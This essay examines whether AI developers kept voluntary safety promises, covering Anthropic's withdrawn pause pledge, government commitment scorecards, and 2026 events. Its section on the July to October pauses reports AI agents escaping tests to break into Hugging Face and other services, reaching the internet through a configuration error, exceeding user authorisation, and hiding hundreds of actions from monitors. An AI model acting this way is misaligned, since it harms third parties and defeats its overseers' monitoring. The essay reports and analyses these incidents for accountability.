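A pause would have cost Anthropic little in 2023, when its revenue was running at roughly $100 million a year. According to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company took in $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. By December 2025 it had reportedly hired a law firm to prepare for a share offering (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). On 12 February 2026, twelve days before version 3.0 took effect, it announced raising $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

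Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion the quarter before. If a pause had held revenue at that level for three months, it would have cost Anthropic about $5 billion, or some fifty times its annual revenue at the time of the promise. This estimate is rough, since existing models would have continued to win some customers.

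The company has also committed to spending that would continue through a pause. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceX up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available. Mowshowitz puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic could afford a pause of some months, because it has about $131 billion on hand and much of the capacity serves customers and would stay useful if training stopped. But contracts this large are hard to reconcile with its 2023 promise to arrange its finances for a pause, which Version 3.0 no longer contains.

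Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' conversations by default. That month it asked people on its free and personal plans to choose whether to allow this, with the permission already switched on. It would keep the data of those who agreed for five years instead of 30 days. Business customers were exempt. Anthropic said the data would improve both its models and its safeguards. The change was not a breach, because Anthropic announced it in advance, applied it only to new or resumed chats and let people refuse. Still, the preselected setting favored the company over users who don't read such notices.

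Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly that democracies should lead in AI. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which he told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without their capital. He added that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Qatar's sovereign fund joined a funding round that September, and MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead another in February 2026.

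This is the closest case to a documented override in Anthropic's record, because Amodei, its leader, described the conflict before the decision and then chose the money. He defended the choice by arguing that investors without control could do limited harm, and that a company has to be at the frontier to influence how the industry behaves. Anthropic used the same argument about the frontier to justify dropping the pause. The argument may be correct in both cases, but a company could use it to excuse almost any concession that helps it grow.

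### The Trust and the share offering

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. In 2023 it added a safeguard of its own, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. The Trust had no veto over the Responsible Scaling Policy, though the board had to consult it about version 3.0. It gained some direct influence in April 2026, when Anthropic gave it the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

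Anthropic published its registration statement for a share offering on 26 October 2026. The filing describes a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, held by a company whose members are initially the seven founders (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders, together with the employees, to overrule the Trust until the share disappears. He considers the Trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

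Public shareholders will therefore have very little power to push the company to grow. This protects the mission from shareholder pressure, but not from pressure to keep up with rivals. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had any public shareholders, while the founders who had made the promise were still in charge.

In the filing, Anthropic mentions its "Company Purpose", to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, and also writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Companies normally include such disclaimers to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic also warns more specifically that competition, the loss of senior staff or rapid growth could draw it away from its mission and damage its culture, according to the Greek outlet newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic has thus told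 investors that the mechanism critics describe is a real risk.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also admits new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In 2023 the company promised to pause in exactly that situation. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic now rules out slowing frontier AI development on its own, and that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. It tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Success would bring it to its own policy's threshold for automated AI research. At that threshold, the policy calls for some of the strongest safeguards, but it requires Anthropic to wait for them only if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful.

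## Pledges that AI developers signed with governments

Anthropic acted alone in making and withdrawing its promise to pause. Developers have also made promises to governments, which may be harder to drop because officials asked for them and competitors signed the same text. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. The commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking them, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

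### Turning eight commitments into 480 scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored each case separately, agreeing on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the other 117.

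One indicator is based on a promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", a way to catch employees who try to steal model weights. A company earned the point if its published documents showed it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services. Anthropic scored 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. OpenAI scored 0 because the researchers found no evidence of one. Nvidia and Salesforce, which sell insider threat detection to customers, also scored 0 because neither had said it protects its own models this way. The point was worth a third of a company's score for weight security and one-thirtieth of its total.

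The average company earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 points out of 30. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
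| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (having testers try to make a model misbehave) | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The study's summary gives an average score of 17 percent for weight security, with 11 companies at zero, while its detailed scores give an average of 23 percent, with ten at zero. The two differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, gets no points in the summary but automatically gets full points in the detailed scores, as it isn't known to develop frontier models. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best of the rest, with two points out of three. Eight companies that don't generate audio or images also automatically got full points for marking such content. Without all these automatic points, the overall average would be about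 50 percent.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. But the gap comes entirely from the six early signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Those six averaged 74 percent, while Inflection, the seventh, scored 37 percent. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large or well-funded developer. Each of the six also received two points for sharing information because it belonged to the Forum.

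### Silence, breach and undeserved points

The study's main limitation is that a company may have scored zero on a commitment it kept but did not publicly document. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of their actions. A company might guard its model weights strictly and say nothing about it, partly because a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the security points, so the others could probably disclose more.

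Some of the zero scores may also be for models that the commitments didn't cover. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any model released by then, including GPT-4. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and they took Microsoft's to be Phi-4, a deliberately small model.

Other scores are probably too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child protection organisations, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. In March 2024, during the period they studied, Meta's managers refused to add controls that would let parents turn off its chatbots. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats a few months before it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees.

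The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed. A company that promises to keep doing what it already does can score well even if the promise has no effect.

### Scores where compliance also pays

If companies kept these promises only when it suited them, they should score higher on actions that also help their business. Public reporting is the best test of this because companies promised to publish, so publishing nothing breaks the promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five reported safety evaluations covering severe risks such as weapons or child abuse, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. The commitments did allow companies to withhold dangerous details, and some published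 safety results that were too narrow to earn the point. Still, such a large gap within one commitment is what critics would expect.

The other results fit the pattern less well. Rewards for people who report flaws are cheap for a large company and work better when more people know about them, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release, although its testers might have found a problem that delayed a launch. A firm that cared only about money might do the same to win officials' goodwill. There was no penalty for breaking the promises, so L in the condition for keeping a promise was zero, and companies had little to lose except reputation.

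### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included most of the large American developers as well as Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risks, and the company had to commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them.

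This deadline makes compliance easier to judge than almost anything in the White House text. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed the companies with published frameworks. Ten of the original 16 signatories were on it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Several had published only days before the summit. xAI had published a draft that did not apply to its existing models. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, were not on the list. Unless they had published something that METR didn't count, they broke the commitment.

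Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it when following it means stopping work. The Seoul clause on not developing a model closely resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. Anthropic can argue that it still complies because each company sets its own thresholds, but the clause made no exception for what rivals do.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google met the Seoul deadline but then faced a complaint about another part of the commitments. The signatories had promised to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly and to explain whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, claiming that it beat competitors on standard tests by "meaningful margins". The release came without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a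 model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

In August, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside testing, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

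That reply answered one of the lawmakers' questions, but it came five months after the release. Google has a narrow defense on timing, because the Seoul text set no date for reports on individual models and Google called the March version a preview. The lawmakers recognized this gap when they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. But a preview available to the public can do the same harm as a finished product, so Google at least failed to serve the purpose of the promise. It had favorable test scores ready on the first day and the safety information three weeks later. Competition with other developers may explain that order, though no internal document has emerged to show it.

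Other companies also disclosed less than their pledges suggested. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". That argument isn't absurd, since OpenAI had stronger models at the time. But if developers can decide which of their products count as frontier models, they can choose when their promises apply.

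### Grades from an outside panel

For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a pause in AI development, collected information on 35 indicators from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Eight outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

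A panel that graded the quality of AI developers' practices gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got more than a D for its plans to control highly capable AI. Because the grades measure the quality of a company's practices, a developer can keep every promise it made and still get a poor grade. Meta earned two-thirds of the points for the White House commitments, which required much less than the panel did.

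Apart from Microsoft, which the panel did not grade, the same three developers lead both rankings. That agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both projects relied heavily on what companies chose to publish, which favors developers with good lawyers and large communications staffs.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers who studied chemical companies could compare membership of a voluntary programme with actual pollution. The American industry's trade association created the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after public trust had collapsed following disasters such as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not set an amount. One of the association's board members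 described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association expelled nobody.

In 2000 two business scholars, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members had reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. Federal law required plants to report their emissions, so the researchers had data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was:

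weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity).

The reportable quantity is the size of spill at which a company must notify the authorities. It is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the first counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and compared that with its actual emissions. They counted a plant as improved if its emissions fell relative to similar plants from one year to the next.

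Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others of their size and type. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. The evidence therefore doesn't show that membership made companies' performance better or worse. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that it would probably have made anyway.

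King and Lenox explain the result by the benefits of membership. Heavy polluters gained the most from joining, because the programme made them look like their cleaner competitors. They could then adopt the codes on paper and save the cost of carrying them out, since nobody checked. The programme also existed to protect a shared reputation, which an association can improve by changing what the public believes as well as what its members do.

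Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger partly supports this account. Using data up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 percent, but found that it sharply reduced accidents. Members may have used what they learned from one another where it also saved them money, since an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbors.

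The nuclear power industry's programme had stronger backing, because its institute could take its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from outsiders who know enough to judge members' conduct. In 2002 the chemical industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, often use third parties to check compliance, and have a way to write new rules as conditions change.

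The 2023 White House commitments were weak by that list. Like Responsible Care, they mostly specified activities rather than results, and they let each company judge itself. AI is also harder to study, because King and Lenox could measure pollution directly, while Wang and colleagues could only count what companies had published about their own conduct.

### The White House accord of September 2026

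On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that adds outside checks to the earlier pledges. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

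Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that tests these controls and makes sure someone fixes any faults;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

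Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it adds no new legal requirements. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts it with a June order for a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release, and describes the accord as a turn towards a lighter approach. Trump called this approach "self-policing".

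The auditor is the most important addition, because neither the 2023 commitments nor the early version of Responsible Care had one. But the accord names no common auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company picks its own auditor and can agree with it on what to examine. The auditor reports to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers requires publication of the findings. An honest board would learn about failures sooner, but the public might never learn about them. In the condition for keeping a promise, a private audit does little to raise p, the chance that outsiders can prove a breach, and L is still zero.

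Some signatories had already promised parts of this. OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee that can halt a release, and Anthropic's policy requires an outside check of its procedures about once a year. The accord may change little for them. It could change more at Meta and Nvidia if their auditors examine how they protect their models, since neither company earned any points for weight security under the 2023 commitments.

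In early December there was still more planning than action to report. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says that administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have the board committee review its compliance. Outsiders can easily check that a company has hired an auditor if it names the firm, but they can't judge the quality of its internal standards unless it publishes them.

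The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about 1 February 2027). Officials writing that report can see whether the companies met the December dates, and could recommend making the audits compulsory if the companies missed them.

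## Decisions in which AI developers gave up revenue or speed

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each turned down business or slowed their own work, and gave safety as a reason. These decisions are the best evidence against the claim that firms choose growth whenever it conflicts with their stated values. The evidence is strongest where the gain from abandoning a stated value was large enough that an unscrupulous firm would have abandoned it.

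### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms of their $200 million contract of July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set a deadline and threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, knew of this threat when he publicly refused the Pentagon's terms the day before the deadline.

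President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth carried out his threat under two laws (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

The contract was worth only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so losing it would prove little about the company's motives. The designation was a much bigger threat, because many of Anthropic's business customers also sell to the military. Its finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company had a reason to give a high figure, since it was asking the court to block the designation. Its revenue still grew by 45 percent in the third quarter. But the loss Anthropic feared is better evidence of its motives than its actual loss.

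Within hours of the deadline, a rival, OpenAI, announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "illegal and baseless" and "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The designations rest on different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the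 law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers "any person".

The majority of the Washington judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation. The government had shown that Claude once declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The judges did not find that Anthropic had hostile intentions, and the dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

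The courts also disagreed about the government's reasons. The California judge found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The Washington majority found that the government issued the order because Anthropic had refused a contract term. The second finding was a legal defeat for Anthropic, but if it is correct, the case is better evidence of the company's sincerity, because Anthropic could have avoided the order by accepting the term.

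Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026). The FASCSA designation remains in force, but a permanent injunction blocks the other designation, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon had given itself until 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic. Contractors must remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

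Self-interest explains part of the refusal. Anthropic competes for researchers, some of whom might have left if it had given way, and Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend. Amodei had also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so refusing also protected the company from the consequences of its product picking the wrong target. The limits were narrow, too, since Anthropic was willing to do most other military work. Even so, a firm that cared only about money probably couldn't have counted on new app users to make up for a loss of billions. Anthropic had stated its limits before the dispute and kept them under a specific threat. No other decision by an AI developer in 2026 counts as strongly against the critics' third premise.

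### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and an attacker could have used the same skill to break into systems. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws first, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. It set no date for a wider release and said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

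Anthropic gave up the revenue from selling its best model to ordinary customers, and did not estimate how much that was. The $100 million in free use is valued at list price, so it cost the company less than that. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found it a clear advance at cyberattacks, which confirms the danger but doesn't establish that Anthropic kept the model from ordinary customers for that reason.

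Anthropic may also have restricted the release out of self-interest. If criminals had used a public version to attack hospitals or banks, the company might have faced lawsuits and new regulation. Very large models need scarce chips to run, so it may not have been able to serve everyone anyway. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, particularly among the large firms that can afford it. These considerations make G smaller than it first appears. The restricted release was probably a good decision, but an unscrupulous firm might well have made it too.

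Anthropic also stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, which came six weeks after the company withdrew its promise to pause. The decision is evidence of good judgment in April, but it gives outsiders no rule for predicting what the company will do with the next such model.

### The pauses from July to October

In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Then, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a configuration error to reach a chatbot on the internet. Both companies stopped some of their work:

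| What the developer stopped | How long | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI |

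Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during OpenAI's August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also kept selling its existing models and began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It therefore gave up some speed on later models but little or no current revenue.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no sum. It also reports that the company now runs software that monitors its most capable models for signs of unauthorised activity whenever they use tools in training or tests. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers, although the share varies widely.

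If a job needs 100 units of computing power, monitoring brings the total to 120. A team that still has only 100 units must therefore shrink the job to

100 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83 units,

a loss of about 17 percent, equivalent to leaving its chips idle for two months of every year. The two pauses in the table with stated lengths add up to 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year. For the work that OpenAI monitors, permanent monitoring may thus cost more than the pauses that drew the headlines. It is also better evidence of a change in the company's practice, as long as it lasts.

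OpenAI ended the September pause after having teams of agents try to break out of its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the outside. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, but will train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's assurance that agents had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a rather modest standard, and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. The public learned of the restart three weeks later.

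Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found that agents could hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Rivals had little time to benefit. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, but it must have trained the model before then. Any effect of the eleven lost days would appear in a comparison of later models, and it would be hard to separate from other influences on release dates.

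An unscrupulous firm would also have stopped for a while, because breaking into other companies' computers invites lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, and agents that can escape can also damage their developer's own systems. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. By September, a senator was investigating the company, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is harder to explain by embarrassment alone why OpenAI kept internet access off after the restart, because this slows research even after press coverage has faded. The restriction still protects OpenAI from another costly accident.

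### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its flagship, in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI acted on a test result, before customers had used the model, which makes the decision more impressive than a pause after a break-in.

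The cost to OpenAI of holding back the release is unknown. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra revenue a better version would have brought, and perhaps some customers who moved to a competitor. Businesses are also unlikely to pay much for an agent that exceeds its instructions. After two embarrassing incidents in three months, a third involving paying customers could have hurt the planned share offering more than a delay would. The public evidence is a press report, and the test results would show how close the decision was. Almost any company would have held back a model that failed badly, so a narrow failure would be much better evidence of restraint.

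### A pause after an accident and a pause under a rule

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached it, the company extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. That step followed a published rule, but immediately after the attack, weeks before reaching that conclusion, OpenAI had already stopped its models from running code in research.

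After a public accident such as a break-in, a company gains less by continuing as before, because another incident could close the whole programme. It is also more likely to be punished, because investigators are already looking. Honest and unscrupulous firms will both stop, so outsiders can't tell them apart. By contrast, a rule can require a company to stop when only its own tests show a danger. If the company obeys when nobody outside would notice it carrying on, it gives up revenue or speed it could have kept.

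Customers, rivals and regulators can also read a rule's threshold in advance and ask whether the company has reached it. When a company pauses after an accident, it chooses what to stop, for how long, and what counts as fixed. That pause may still address the problem better, since engineers know exactly what went wrong, whereas whoever wrote the rule had to guess. But it is little evidence of what the company would do without an accident.

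Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have held back its largest training run if Astra had approached the Critical level during an uneventful summer, and the next case may not settle the question either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. OpenAI says the new version will go further. Anthropic also rewrote its rules as its models neared the upper thresholds, and withdrew its promise to pause. Two things to look for in OpenAI's new framework are a result that obliges the company to stop training and a requirement that someone other than the people running the training decide when it may restart.

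### The calls to slow down

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter about pacing AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

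1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of the three-step plan its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed for slowing the industry. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

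Zuckerberg disagreed, suggesting on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example is fair, since a company can hold back a risky product without an agreement among competitors. He also had a commercial reason to object. Limits on the speed of progress tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. By the same reasoning, Amodei and Altman could favor a slowdown because their companies would enter it in the lead.

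One reason not to count the call as a sacrifice is that Amodei wrote in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some sceptics took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering, although a call for slower growth is unlikely to attract future shareholders. How much Anthropic would give up depends on whether others join, and that soon looked unlikely. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times described the proposal as a way to exclude China.

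*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports the claim about revenue, but outsiders can't easily check the claim about its lead because only the company knows how soon it could have released each model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

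### Whether the evaluators have started work

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question these without revealing what Anthropic removed.

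Two other evaluators have started on weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage of its work.

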